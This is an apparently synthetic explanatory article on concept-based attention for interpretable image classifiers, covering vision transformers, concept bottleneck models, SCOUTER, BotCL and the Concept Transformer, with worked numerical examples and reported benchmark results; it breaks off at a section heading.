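# Concept-based attention in vision and multimodal transformers

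## Attention, concepts and what it means to trace a prediction

Concept-based attention is a family of designs for neural networks that classify images, alone or together with text, sound or other inputs. Such a network contains units that represent concepts people can name, such as "black wing" for a bird or "cyst" for a medical scan, and it computes its prediction from the amount of attention each unit receives. This design is meant to let a person trace the prediction, which means finding out which concepts raised the score of a class and where in the image the evidence for them lay.

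Researchers use the word "concept" loosely. According to *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024), it most commonly means anything people can describe in natural language, from a part of an object (a beak) to a property of a whole scene (sunny). Some designs use a list of concepts fixed before training, while others learn units during training that people interpret afterwards.

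### From an image to patch tokens

Most of these designs build on the vision transformer, which *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapted from a network for translating text. The model cuts an image of H × W pixels into N = HW/P² square patches of P × P pixels. A 224 × 224 image with 16 × 16 patches gives a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches. The model lists the colour values of each patch and multiplies the list by a learned matrix, which turns the patches into vectors of the same length (768 numbers in the smallest of the three standard model sizes). It then adds a learned position embedding to each vector, because nothing else in the sequence records where a patch came from. The sequence also includes one extra learned vector, the CLS token, which is used to collect a summary of the whole image.

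The sequence passes through a stack of layers, twelve in the smallest model. Each layer uses attention to exchange information between the vectors, then transforms each vector separately. The vector for each patch is called its patch token. At the end, a classifier head turns the CLS token into one score per class. Everything before the head is the backbone, and concept-based designs usually keep a pretrained backbone and change what follows it. One practical reason is that vision transformers benefit from pretraining on large datasets. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that vision transformers trained only on ImageNet, with its 1.3 million images, scored a few percentage points below comparable convolutional networks, the older standard in computer vision. The transformers matched or beat those networks after pretraining on 14 to 300 million images.

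### Queries, keys and values

Attention lets one vector gather information from others. The item that gathers supplies a query. Each item on offer supplies a key, which the network compares with the query, and a value, which is the content it passes on. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, wrote the operation for many queries at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V:

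Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The product QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, which measures how well they match. For each query, the softmax exponentiates these scores and divides each result by their total, giving positive weights that add up to one. Queries and keys are vectors of length d. If their entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so long vectors produce large scores. Large scores push the softmax to extremes where its gradients almost vanish and training stalls. Dividing the scores by √d before the softmax prevents this. A layer runs several of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own learned projections.

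In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from one set of vectors. Cross-attention relates two sets (Karim and Wildes, 2023, *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation*). Concept-based designs use it to relate patch tokens to vectors that represent concepts.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are two patches and two concepts, "black wing" and "yellow beak", with d = 4. The patches supply the queries, (2, 2, 0, 0) for patch 1 and (1, 1, 1, 1) for patch 2. The concepts supply the keys, (1, 1, 0, 0) for the wing and (0, 0, 1, 1) for the beak. Patch 1 has dot products of 4 with the wing and 0 with the beak, and patch 2 has 2 with each. Dividing by √4 gives 2 and 0 for patch 1, and 1 and 1 for patch 2. The softmax then gives patch 1 a weight of e² / (e² + e⁰) ≈ 0.88 on the wing and 0.12 on the beak, and patch 2 a weight of 0.50 on each.

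Each value now holds two numbers, the evidence for "crow" and the evidence for "blackbird": (3, 1) for the wing and (0, 2) for the beak. The output for patch 1 is 0.88 × (3, 1) + 0.12 × (0, 2) = (2.64, 1.12), and for patch 2 it is (1.5, 1.5). Their average is 2.07 for crow and 1.31 for blackbird. We get the same result if we first average the weights over the patches, which gives 0.69 for the wing and 0.31 for the beak, then multiply these averages by the values and add the results. The two averaged weights are relevance scores, and a reader can check the sum by hand. The Concept Transformer of 2022 relies on this property.

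### Which side competes

The softmax in the formula runs over the keys, so which weights must add up to one depends on whether the keys come from patches or concepts.

| | Scaled score: wing | Scaled score: beak | Softmax over concepts: wing | Softmax over concepts: beak | Softmax over patches: wing | Softmax over patches: beak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
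| Patch 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

When the softmax runs over concepts, each patch's weights sum to one, so a larger weight for the wing leaves less for the beak. When it runs over patches, each concept's weights sum to one across the image, so a larger weight on one patch leaves less for the others. Patch 2 matches the wing and the beak equally well, but under the second scheme it receives 73 per cent of the beak's attention because patch 1 matches the beak worse.

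Both schemes lose information. If the beak is outside the picture and both of its scores are equally low, a softmax over patches still gives it weights of 0.50 and 0.50. The total is the same as for a visible beak, so the weights alone cannot show that the beak is absent. With a softmax over concepts, the weights for a patch of empty sky still sum to 1 across the listed concepts, even if none of them matches it.

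The choice affects performance too. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced a module in which a handful of vectors, called slots, each come to represent one object in a scene. The slots supply the queries, so the ordinary formula would normalise over the image features. The module instead normalises over the slots, so no part of the image is left out. *When Slots Compete* (2026) compares this to soft k-means clustering, with the slots as cluster centres. A second step rescales each slot's weights to add up to one across the image; in the example above, the wing's 0.88 and 0.50 would become 0.64 and 0.36. When Locatello and colleagues switched the softmax back to the image features, the slots no longer influenced one another, and the module became markedly worse at discovering objects without labels and at predicting their properties.

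### Location without meaning

An ordinary vision transformer already produces attention maps. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) describes taking the weights that link the CLS token to the patches and arranging them on the original grid, which gives one heat map per attention head. These maps show only locations, so a bright area on a bird's wing could mean that the wing's colour, shape or feather pattern mattered. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) shows that for one photograph of a dog, the maps of evidence for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

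Even the image locations that attention highlights are less certain than they appear. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some attention heads draw on most of the image in the first layers. By the last layer, a patch token holds information from far outside its own patch, so a high weight on that token does not necessarily mean a high weight on the patch's pixels. The same problem arises when the queries come from concepts instead of the CLS token. Researchers also dispute whether attention weights explain a prediction at all, since the weights do not directly determine the output, as Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) note in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*.

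One response is to analyse the trained model in terms of concepts. A typical method collects examples with and without a concept, finds the direction in the network's activations that separates them, and measures how a class score changes along that direction. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) automates much of this. It generates candidate attributes for each class, finds matching regions with a segmentation model, and subtracts the average activation of other concepts' regions from the average for the concept's own regions. It produces concept heat maps for convolutional networks. For vision transformers it gives only a global account of each class, and the paper leaves localised concept explanations as an open problem.

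Rudin objects to explaining models after the fact. An explanation that agreed with the model everywhere would be the model itself, so a separate explanation has to be wrong somewhere, and its user cannot tell where. Rudin proposes building models whose own computation people can follow instead.

### The concept bottleneck model

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the standard form of that alternative for concepts. The model's prediction is f(g(x)), where g maps the image x to a list of concept scores and f maps the scores to a class. Since f receives only the scores, the image can affect the prediction only through them. To convert an existing network, one resizes a layer to have one unit per concept and adds a loss that trains each unit to match human labels for its concept.

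Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts. The independent scheme trains f on the true concept labels. The sequential scheme trains g first, then trains f on g's predictions. The joint scheme trains both together on the class loss plus λ times the concept loss, so when λ is small, the network's concept predictions can depart from the labels if that improves classification.

Koh and colleagues used two datasets, one of which was CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011), which most later work on concept-based attention also uses. It contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, about 59 per species. Each photograph is labeled with 312 yes-or-no attributes and which of them are visible. The attribute labels are noisy because each came from a single crowdworker who was not a bird expert, and one worker might call a belly red where another would call it rufous. Koh and colleagues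 therefore took a majority vote within each species and kept the 112 attributes that were present in at least ten species after the vote.

The vote gives every training photograph of a species the same concept labels, even when males differ from females or a branch hides the wing. A network that recognises the species can therefore reproduce all 112 labels without using the wing or the beak. In any CUB result that uses such labels, high concept accuracy is weak evidence that the network detects the attributes themselves.

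On CUB, the black-box baseline, which is the same network without concept training, misclassified 17.5 per cent of test images. The joint model misclassified 19.9 per cent, the independent model 24.0 per cent and the sequential model 24.3 per cent. The joint and sequential models did slightly better than the baseline at grading arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical concepts. Training with concepts also made them easier to recover. A linear probe used to predict the 112 bird attributes from the trained CUB baseline was wrong 9 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for the bottleneck models.

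The bottleneck permits interventions, in which a person replaces a wrong concept score with the right one and f recomputes the prediction. On the x-rays, correcting two concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 grades to about 0.3. On CUB, corrections helped the independent and sequential models but not the joint one, which had been the most accurate of the three. Koh and colleagues suspected that their makeshift way of overwriting its scores was partly to blame. The x-ray results suggest that joint training itself may also be at fault. There, a joint model trained with too small a λ became slightly worse when given the true concepts, because its scores had drifted away from the concepts they were named after.

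*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reinforced this doubt when it found that the learned concepts corresponded to nothing meaningful in the image. Researchers use the term leakage when concept scores carry extra information about the class. Newer versions also do without human concept labels. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes one in which a language model proposes the concepts and the training signal comes from CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text, so the concepts are only as reliable as CLIP's scores.

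A standard concept bottleneck also gives each concept a single score for the whole image, so it doesn't show where the concept appears. Attention maps show locations but don't name the concepts found there. Attention over concepts is meant to provide both in a single computation.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attempt to trace a prediction may succeed by one of two standards, faithfulness or plausibility, and fail by the other. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, and plausibility as how convincing people find it.

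An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate component trained on human-written explanations to generate text justifying each prediction. For a photograph of a crow, it might mention black wings, as a person would, but the text need not reflect what the classifier computed.

Another experiment by Koh and colleagues illustrates the reverse case. They cut the birds out of the CUB photographs and pasted each species onto its own type of background, so that every black-billed cuckoo in the training set appeared on a forest path. They then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The black-box baseline misclassified 63 per cent of the test images, against 48 to 50 per cent for the bottleneck models, because it had relied heavily on the backgrounds. An explanation such as "cuckoo, because of the forest path" would therefore be fairly faithful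 for many of its predictions, but a birdwatcher would not accept it.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that neither human ratings nor human labels can test faithfulness, since both measure agreement with what people expect. By that standard, if a concept map highlights the wing that annotators marked, this shows only that the map is plausible. Tests of faithfulness interfere with the model, for instance by erasing the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and checking whether the prediction changes. These tests also rest on assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, reports that conclusions can vary between tasks and models and treats validation as an open problem.

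Work on concept-based attention often claims faithfulness by design. *Concept-Centric Transformers* (2023), for example, bases this claim on the linear step from the crow example, in which each concept adds a known amount to each class score. This shows how the last step uses the concepts, but not whether the unit labelled "black wing" responds to black wings, to the species as a whole or to the forest behind the bird. Jacovi and Goldberg want such models to face the same tests as post-hoc explanations, with results reported as a matter of degree.

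## Slots that look for classes and concepts, 2020 to 2023

Slot attention began as a way to separate the objects in a picture. Between 2020 and 2023, a group at Osaka University used it to build two image classifiers. SCOUTER gives each class its own slot, while BotCL learns a fixed number of concepts and classifies images using only those. Neither model receives human labels for concepts, so the meaning of the learned slots and concepts has to come from other parts of the training.

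### Slot attention, step by step

The module takes in N feature vectors, one for each position in the image, and returns K slots. Locatello and colleagues draw the K starting vectors at random from a single Gaussian distribution, whose mean and variance the network learns. In each round, learned linear projections turn the slots into queries and the features into keys and values. The module then computes attention with the softmax over the slots, as described above, so the slots compete for each feature. For each slot, it averages the values using the slot's rescaled weights. A small network called a gated recurrent unit (GRU) merges this average into the slot by computing how much of the old vector to keep and how much to overwrite. The updated slots supply the queries for the next round.

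The rounds matter because the slots start out random. If one slot happens to match a cube slightly better than the others, it absorbs some of the cube's features, so in the next round it matches the cube better and covers more of it. Locatello and colleagues used three rounds in training. After the first round, slots may still cover parts of several objects, but by the second they have begun to specialise in single ones.

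In the main test, the model was trained to reconstruct images. A decoder turned each slot into a partial image with a mask, and the masked images had to add up to the original. On scenes of up to six computer-generated solids, the masks scored 98.8 for agreement with the true outlines, where 0 is random grouping and 100 is a perfect match. Without the learned projections, normalisation layers and GRU, the module is a form of soft k-means clustering, and it scored 75.5.

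Any slot can hold any object. Shuffling the starting vectors shuffles the outputs in the same way, so slot 3 may hold a cube in one image and a sphere in the next. This lets the module handle more objects in testing than in training. However, a classifier that gives each slot a fixed weight works only if slot 3 represents the same thing every time. The module may also group by colour or position instead of by object if that helps with the training task. Locatello and colleagues used only artificial images, and they wrote that more study was needed on how useful the attention weights are for explaining predictions.

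### SCOUTER: one slot for each class

*SCOUTER* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tied each slot to a class. Its module replaces the classifier head on top of a convolutional backbone. It first reduces the backbone's features to 64 channels and sets negative values to zero. Each class has a learned slot vector, which the module updates for three rounds as before, except that a sigmoid replaces the softmax. The sigmoid maps each dot product independently to a number between 0 and 1, so slots no longer compete for features, and a slot that matches nothing can have attention near 0 everywhere. The classes compete only at the end, when a softmax turns their scores into probabilities.

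To score a class, SCOUTER sums the image features weighted by the slot's attention, then adds up the 64 resulting numbers. One gets the same result by first adding up the channels at each position p, which gives a single map m shared by all classes, and then weighting that map by the attention A of class l:

score of class l = Σₚ Aₗₚ mₚ

Since m is the same for every class, two classes can differ in score only if their attention differs. In an invented image with two positions and m = (4, 1), a crow slot with attention (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7, and a blackbird slot with attention (0.2, 0.6) scores 0.2 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4. SCOUTER's heat map shows only the attention, so its brightest position may not be the one that contributed most to the score. The blackbird map is brightest at position 2, which contributed 0.6, although position 1 contributed 0.8.

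Li and colleagues also trained a negative version, which multiplies every score by −1. Attention and m never fall below zero, so the highest possible score is 0. The correct class approaches it by having almost no attention anywhere, and each wrong class needs strong attention to push its score down. On a photograph of a hen, the map for "cock" therefore marks evidence that the bird is not a cock. On a handwritten 7, the horizontal stroke counts against the digit 1. The intended users included doctors, who need reasons to rule out a disease as well as to diagnose one. But the positive and negative versions are separately trained networks, so the positive network may reject a class for a different reason than the one the negative map shows.

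With the class loss alone, some slots attend to a large part of the image. SCOUTER therefore adds an area loss, which is λ times the sum of all the attention weights. On the first 100 classes of ImageNet, raising λ from 1 to 10 shrank the attended area for the correct class by about 70 per cent and had no clear effect on accuracy. A larger λ also changed the evidence the negative network used to rule out "cock" for a hen, from the neck feathers to the wattle. Since either feature was enough to classify the bird, the designer's choice of λ partly determines which explanation the user gets.

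On ImageNet, accuracy stayed close to the black-box baseline. Across three backbone sizes, the positive version scored 79.9 to 82.5 per cent on the 100 classes, and the baseline scored 80.8 to 82.6. On 100 bird species from CUB, the positive version scored 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points below the baseline, and the negative version 0.5 to 1.6 points below.

Li and colleagues scored the maps on precision, deletion and insertion. Precision is the share of a map's total weight that falls inside the annotators' box around the object, so it measures plausibility. Deletion comes closer to measuring faithfulness. It removes pixels from the image, the most highlighted first, and a low score means that accuracy fell quickly. Insertion starts from a blank image and adds the most highlighted pixels first. At λ = 10 the positive version had a precision of 0.926, against 0.894 for the best of ten established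 heat-map methods. Its best deletion score was 0.142, at λ = 3, against 0.302 for the best established method. At λ = 10 its deletion score worsened to 0.271, so the setting with the most plausible maps was also the least faithful of the three by this test. The established methods were explaining an ordinary classifier, so part of their gap with the positive version may come from how each network reacts to missing pixels.

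### E-SCOUTER, the 2024 version

SCOUTER's training became unstable and often failed above 100 classes. *Explainable Image Recognition via Enhanced Slot-attention Based Classifier* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) attributed the failures to excessive attention values and added a normalisation step that divides each of a slot's attention weights by their sum plus 1. This hardly changes weak attention but keeps each slot's total below 1. A sum of 0.1 becomes about 0.09, and a sum of 99 becomes 0.99.

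The new version, E-SCOUTER, can clearly handle more classes than the original, and it trained stably on all 1,000 in ImageNet. With a ResNet-50 backbone (a standard convolutional network), its positive version reached 76.0 per cent accuracy there, against 75.5 for the black-box baseline. On CUB it still trailed the baseline, with 77.3 per cent against 78.5. The evidence is mixed on whether it is also more interpretable than the original, as Wang and colleagues claim. On 200 ImageNet classes, the older SCOUTER had slightly better precision and deletion scores, while E-SCOUTER did better on insertion and on two measures of how the maps respond to disturbed images.

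In both versions, each slot's name comes from the class labels, so its meaning is known. As with any heat map, though, a bright patch shows only where the evidence was.

### BotCL: from attention maps to concept activations

A year before E-SCOUTER, the same group put a layer of concepts between the image and the classes. *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Bottleneck Concept Learner (BotCL), which learns k concepts while it learns to classify. The classifier head receives only these concepts as input.

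BotCL's convolutional backbone, a ResNet, turns a 224 × 224 photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of feature vectors without patch tokens or transformer layers. (Concept-Centric Transformers later put slots inside the classifier head of a vision transformer.) Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that ResNet features can draw on most or all of the image, so the evidence for a concept may lie outside the region its map highlights.

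The name "slot attention" also fits loosely here. Each concept has one learned embedding that is the same for every image, and in the paper's equations, the model applies attention once, without a GRU. The model passes the concept embedding and the grid of features through small networks, takes their dot products, and normalises the results into an attention map with one value per position. According to the *Supplementary Materials of Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (2023), the model uses a plain sigmoid to normalise the results for photographs, because the colour and shape of the same spot may belong to two concepts. For handwritten digits, it multiplies the sigmoid by a softmax over concepts, which restores some competition between concepts.

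BotCL then condenses the attention map a of each concept into a single number, the concept activation:

t = tanh(Σₘ aₘ)

The sum runs over the positions m, and tanh maps it to the range from 0 to 1. If the concept is absent, every aₘ can be near 0, and so can t. A softmax over patches would not allow this. If one position has attention 0.9 and the rest have none, t is 0.72, and with two such positions it is 0.95. Adding more makes little difference, so t mostly indicates whether the concept is present and depends little on its size.

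Because the attention is summed over positions, a concept can count as fully present even when its attention map looks almost blank. For example, if all 49 positions have attention of only 0.05, the sum is 2.45 and t is 0.985.

The classifier head is one matrix W with no bias term, and the class scores are Wt, where t holds the concept activations. Each concept therefore adds its activation times its weight to a class score. Suppose "wing" has an activation of 0.95 and weights of 3 for crow and 1 for blackbird, and "beak" has an activation of 0.10 and weights of 0 for crow and 2 for blackbird. Crow then scores 2.85 and blackbird 1.15. Weights can be negative, so the presence of a concept can count against a class. For one photograph of a yellow-headed blackbird, the two largest contributions came from concepts that seem to mark the breast and the head.

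### The losses and the failures they prevent

Any k numbers that separate the classes can give a low classification loss, so this loss alone doesn't prevent one concept from marking a wing in one photograph and a foot in the next. BotCL therefore adds four weighted terms to the class loss. The first is either a reconstruction loss or a contrastive loss, depending on the images.

**Reconstruction.** A decoder reconstructs the image from t alone, and the loss is the squared difference from the original. The decoder cannot do this if the concepts record nothing about the image's content. The method suits digits because a given stroke nearly always appears in the same place. The contents of a photograph can be anywhere, and a few dozen presence scores cannot encode their positions, so Wang and colleagues use the contrastive loss for photographs.

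To compute the contrast loss, the model rescales each concept activation to t̂ = 2t − 1, so that absent is −1 and present is +1, and takes the dot product of two images' activations. A sigmoid turns this into a similarity between 0 and 1. The loss raises the similarity of two images from the same class and lowers it for two from different classes. Same-class pairs are rare in a training batch, so the loss gives them more weight. The loss makes concepts recur within a class and differ between classes. In the ablation tests it nearly always raised accuracy, and it helped most on CUB and a set of synthetic shapes.

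The contrastive loss uses the same class labels as the classifier, so it rewards the model for giving every photograph of a species the same concept activations, much as the species-level vote on CUB's labels does in supervised models. The risk is that a concept can satisfy the loss by responding to the species as a whole.

**Consistency.** For each concept, the model sums the image features weighted by the attention map to summarize what the concept attended to. The consistency loss encourages high cosine similarity between these summaries across the images in a batch where the concept is more active than average. This discourages a concept from marking a wing in one image and a foot in another.

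The **distinctiveness loss** averages each concept's summary over the batch and penalises similarity between different concepts. Without it, several concepts could all cover the bird's head and leave the rest of the bird uncovered.

**Quantisation.** The penalty, (|t̂| − 1)², is 0 when t is 0 or 1 and largest when t is 0.5, so it keeps the activations close to binary. When Wang and colleagues raised its weight, accuracy fell. They explain that t had also been carrying other information, such as the area a concept occupies. This is a form of leakage, because the classifier was using information about size from a score meant to record presence.

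Changing the weights of the consistency and distinctiveness losses hardly affected accuracy on CUB or ImageNet, although training failed when the weights were large. A model can evidently classify about equally well with different sets of concepts, so accuracy can't be used to judge whether the concepts make sense.

### Accuracy

Wang and colleagues compared BotCL with a black-box baseline and two earlier concept-based designs, SENN and ProtoPNet. SENN learns concepts by reconstructing the image, and ProtoPNet compares image regions with learned prototypes. For photographs, the baseline and BotCL both used a ResNet-18 backbone, and BotCL had 50 concepts.

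| Accuracy in per cent | CUB | ImageNet, first 200 classes | Handwritten digits | Synthetic shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box baseline | 73.1 | 78.6 | 98.8 | 99.9 |
| BotCL, contrastive loss | 74.0 | 79.5 | 98.0 | 99.8 |
| BotCL, reconstruction loss | 69.3 | 72.0 | 98.3 | 78.5 |
| ProtoPNet | 72.5 | 75.2 | 98.1 | 99.2 |
| SENN | 64.2 | 67.3 | 98.5 | 98.4 |

With the contrastive loss, BotCL beat the baseline by 0.9 percentage points on both photograph datasets. The paper gives no error bars, so this is better read as a tie than as an improvement. Matching the baseline is still notable, because the classifier receives only 50 numbers between 0 and 1. With the reconstruction loss, BotCL scored 3.8 points below the baseline on CUB and 6.6 below it on ImageNet, and it did better than with the contrastive loss only on digits.

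The result does not extend to large problems. With 50 concepts, accuracy dropped below the baseline's once the number of ImageNet classes passed 200. More concepts can help, but only up to a point. On a 50-species subset of CUB, the best number was 150, and training failed at 300 or more. The *Supplementary Materials* recommend BotCL for small and medium-sized tasks and advise tuning the number of concepts for each dataset. That number also affects how fine-grained the concepts are, so a user who wants a few broad concepts may have to accept lower accuracy.

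### A test with known answers

Nobody knows the right set of concepts for photographs of birds, so Wang and colleagues also used a synthetic dataset in which the relevant parts are known. Each image is a 7 × 7 grid with coloured shapes in some of its cells. Five of the fifteen shapes determine the classes, and the other ten are distractors. Each of the fifteen classes is defined by a logical rule, such as "shape 2 or shape 5", and an image can belong to several classes. The researchers trained the model on 18,000 images and tested it on 2,000.

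A concept covers a shape in an image if its attended area includes more than 90 per cent of the shape's cell. The evaluation matches each of the five relevant shapes to one concept to maximize total coverage. Completeness is how often a matched concept covers its shape. Purity is the share of the concept's coverage of the five shapes that falls on its own shape.

With fifteen concepts, BotCL reached a completeness of 0.925 and a purity of 0.744. Concepts from k-means clustering of the backbone's features had a lower completeness (0.816) but a higher purity (0.978). BotCL's concepts rarely missed their shape but often included others. With only five concepts, one for each relevant shape, BotCL's completeness fell to 0.618 and its purity to 0.453, so it did not recover the true parts even with the correct number of concepts.

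The task may account for some of this mixing. Several classes follow an exclusive-or rule, such as "shape 2 or shape 3 but not both", which a single linear layer cannot compute from one yes-or-no score per shape. A model with five pure concepts would therefore have failed on those classes. The k-means concepts were pure, but they supported an accuracy of only 74.7 per cent, against 99.8 per cent for BotCL. When the classifier is this simple, concepts may have to mix parts that a person would keep separate.

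### What people saw in the concepts

Wang and colleagues ran a user study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, showing participants the images that activated a concept most strongly, with the attention map laid over them. Participants described what the highlighted regions had in common by choosing from a fixed vocabulary, or chose "None of them". For birds, the vocabulary covered body parts, colours, textures, actions and backgrounds. Thirty people judged each of 20 bird concepts from a model trained on 50 species. Twenty people judged each of 8 digit concepts; the digit model's other 12 concepts never became active.

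For comparison, the researchers ran two more rounds, one with concepts they had chosen and regions they had marked by hand, and one with random images and highlights.

| | Found a common element | Agreement between participants | Overlap between concepts (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, marked by hand | 0.949 | 0.595 | 0.512 |
| Birds, BotCL | 0.874 | 0.530 | 0.549 |
| Birds, random | 0.212 | 0.198 | 0.574 |
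| Digits, marked by hand | 1.000 | 0.838 | 0.071 |
| Digits, BotCL | 0.825 | 0.581 | 0.199 |
| Digits, random | 0.122 | 0.163 | 0.438 |

The bird concepts come close to the hand-marked ones in the first two columns, but they are closer to the random highlights on overlap, partly because participants chose "wing", "leg", "black" and "perching" for many different concepts. The digit concepts score well below the hand-marked ones on agreement.

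The design also favours BotCL somewhat. Participants saw only the images with the highest activations, where a concept is most likely to look coherent, and they chose from a fixed list of terms, which makes agreement easier than free description would. More importantly, the study measures how plausible the concepts look to people. A participant who sees highlighted wings and picks "wing" is describing the map, but the activation may still depend on something else in the photograph.

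A few of the group's other tests intervene on the model, as a test of faithfulness should. In a network trained on digits, one concept marked the lower part of the vertical stroke in a 9. Setting its activation to zero made the decoder draw something like a 0. When Wang and colleagues switched off a concept that marked a yellow head in a bird network, the images with the most similar activations included more black-headed birds. Switching off a concept for feet changed nothing, since most species share that concept. These are single examples, but they suggest that the activations encode roughly what the maps show.

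For the insertion and deletion tests, the *Supplementary Materials* merge all the concept maps into one heat map, weighting each by the classifier's weight for the correct class. On CUB this map scored 0.718 for insertion and 0.105 for deletion, slightly behind Grad-CAM++, a standard heat-map method, which scored 0.731 and 0.099 on an ordinary ResNet. Because the maps are merged, the tests show whether BotCL highlights the right places but not whether each concept has the right meaning.

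### Concepts without names

BotCL outputs "concept 7", and a person has to look at the examples to decide that it stands for legs. Some concepts are hard to interpret this way. One digit concept responded to the absence of a stroke that would have closed a circle, and most participants could not identify another because its highlights were too faint. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) credits BotCL with adding attention maps to the example images that earlier methods relied on, but still treats interpreting such concepts as an unsolved problem.

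The lack of concept names also limits interventions, because users have no agreed true value to enter for an unlabelled concept. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), which uses both versions of BotCL as baselines, describes such corrections as non-trivial and instead tests negative interventions, which corrupt the scores.

Later work has automated the naming of concepts. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) finds concepts in the features of CLIP's image encoder and labels them with CLIP's text encoder, choosing from the 20,000 most frequent English words. This works because CLIP represents images and words in a common space. BotCL's ResNet has no matching text encoder, so the method cannot be applied to it directly.

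The tests for unlabelled concepts have become stricter too. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a concept's highlighted regions look alike by comparing their features in DINOv2, a separately trained vision network. BotCL's consistency loss makes a similar comparison, but it uses features from the network being trained, which can learn to give similar features to different regions. *CBM-Bench* tested five models that learn without concept labels, but not BotCL. The slot-based design is still in use in *DDxBasis* (2026), a bottleneck for medical images that cites BotCL for the idea of learning concepts without annotation.

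## The Concept Transformer, 2022

Rigotti, Miksovic and colleagues at IBM Research in Zurich introduced the Concept Transformer in *Attention-based Interpretability with Concept Transformers* (2022). Unlike BotCL, it starts from a list of named concepts and learns from human annotations which images, or parts of images, each concept applies to. The module replaces the classifier head, and the whole network trains in one stage with ordinary backpropagation.

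Attention weights are hard to interpret in a deep network because later layers mix and transform whatever the attention gathered. Rigotti and colleagues therefore put the attention over concepts at the end of the network, followed only by a linear step and an average. They describe the explanations as faithful by design, based on the algebra of this final stage, and plausible by construction, based on an extra term in the training loss.

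### The module step by step

The module receives P patch tokens from the backbone and holds C concept embeddings, one for each name on the list. A learned projection turns the patch tokens into the query matrix Q, which has one row per patch. Two more projections turn the concept embeddings into the key matrix K and the value matrix V, which have one row per concept. All rows have length d. The attention matrix is

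A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Its entry αₚₖ is the weight that patch p places on concept k. The softmax runs over the concepts, so the weights of each patch add up to one. A last learned matrix, O, converts values into class scores, and the module averages the result over the patches:

score of class i = (1/P) Σₚ [AVO]ₚᵢ

The concept embeddings start as random numbers, and training adjusts them like any other weights. No description or picture of a black wing goes into the embedding for "black wing". The name refers to a position in the list, say column 17 of A, and only the annotations used in training connect that column with wings.

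### From attention to logistic regression

The matrices V and O depend on the concept embeddings and on learned weights, but not on the image. Their product VO is therefore the same for every image once training ends. It has one row per concept and one column per class, and its entry βₖᵢ is the amount that full attention to concept k would add to the score of class i. Writing out the matrix product gives

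score of class i = (1/P) Σₚ Σₖ αₚₖ βₖᵢ

Since βₖᵢ is the same for every patch, it can move outside the sum over patches:

score of class i = Σₖ γₖ βₖᵢ, where γₖ = (1/P) Σₚ αₚₖ

Here γₖ is the relevance score of concept k, its attention averaged over the patches. A softmax over the classes then gives the probabilities:

Pr(i | x) = softmaxᵢ(Σₖ γₖ(x) βₖᵢ)

This is multinomial logistic regression, a standard model for choosing among several classes, with the relevance scores as inputs. The crow and blackbird example in the first section is a case with two patches, two concepts and two classes. In this form the module is also a concept bottleneck, because the image x can affect the prediction only through γ.

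Unlike BotCL's concept activations, the relevance scores add up to one, because each patch's weights do, so a concept can gain relevance only if others lose it. A relevance score is therefore a share of the attention, not a measure of how clearly the concept is present. If a bird shows a black wing and ten other listed features, "black wing" may get a lower score than it would for a bird that shows only two listed features, even if the wing is equally visible in both photographs.

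In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, which introduced the SENN model, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) gave three reasons why people can follow a linear model. Its inputs correspond to things one can observe, each coefficient gives the size and direction of an input's effect, and the effects add up without interacting. SENN lets the coefficients vary from one example to the next and uses a penalty to keep them stable. In the Concept Transformer the coefficients are constants, so its algebra guarantees the second and third properties, but not that the inputs correspond to something observable.

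The derivation also assumes a single attention head, while Rigotti and colleagues used several in their experiments. Each head has its own attention and its own table of β values, and the class score is the sum over all heads. The score is still linear in the relevance scores of the individual heads. But the published code returns the attention averaged over the heads as the explanation, and this average does not determine the prediction.

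Suppose there are two heads, and attention to "wing" adds 4 times its weight to the crow score in head 1 and nothing in head 2. In one photograph, the weights on "wing" are 0.9 in head 1 and 0.1 in head 2, which adds 3.6 to the crow score. In another, the weights are 0.1 and 0.9, which adds only 0.4. The averaged relevance of "wing" is 0.5 in both photographs, even though its contribution to the crow score differs.

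### Proposition 1 and its proof

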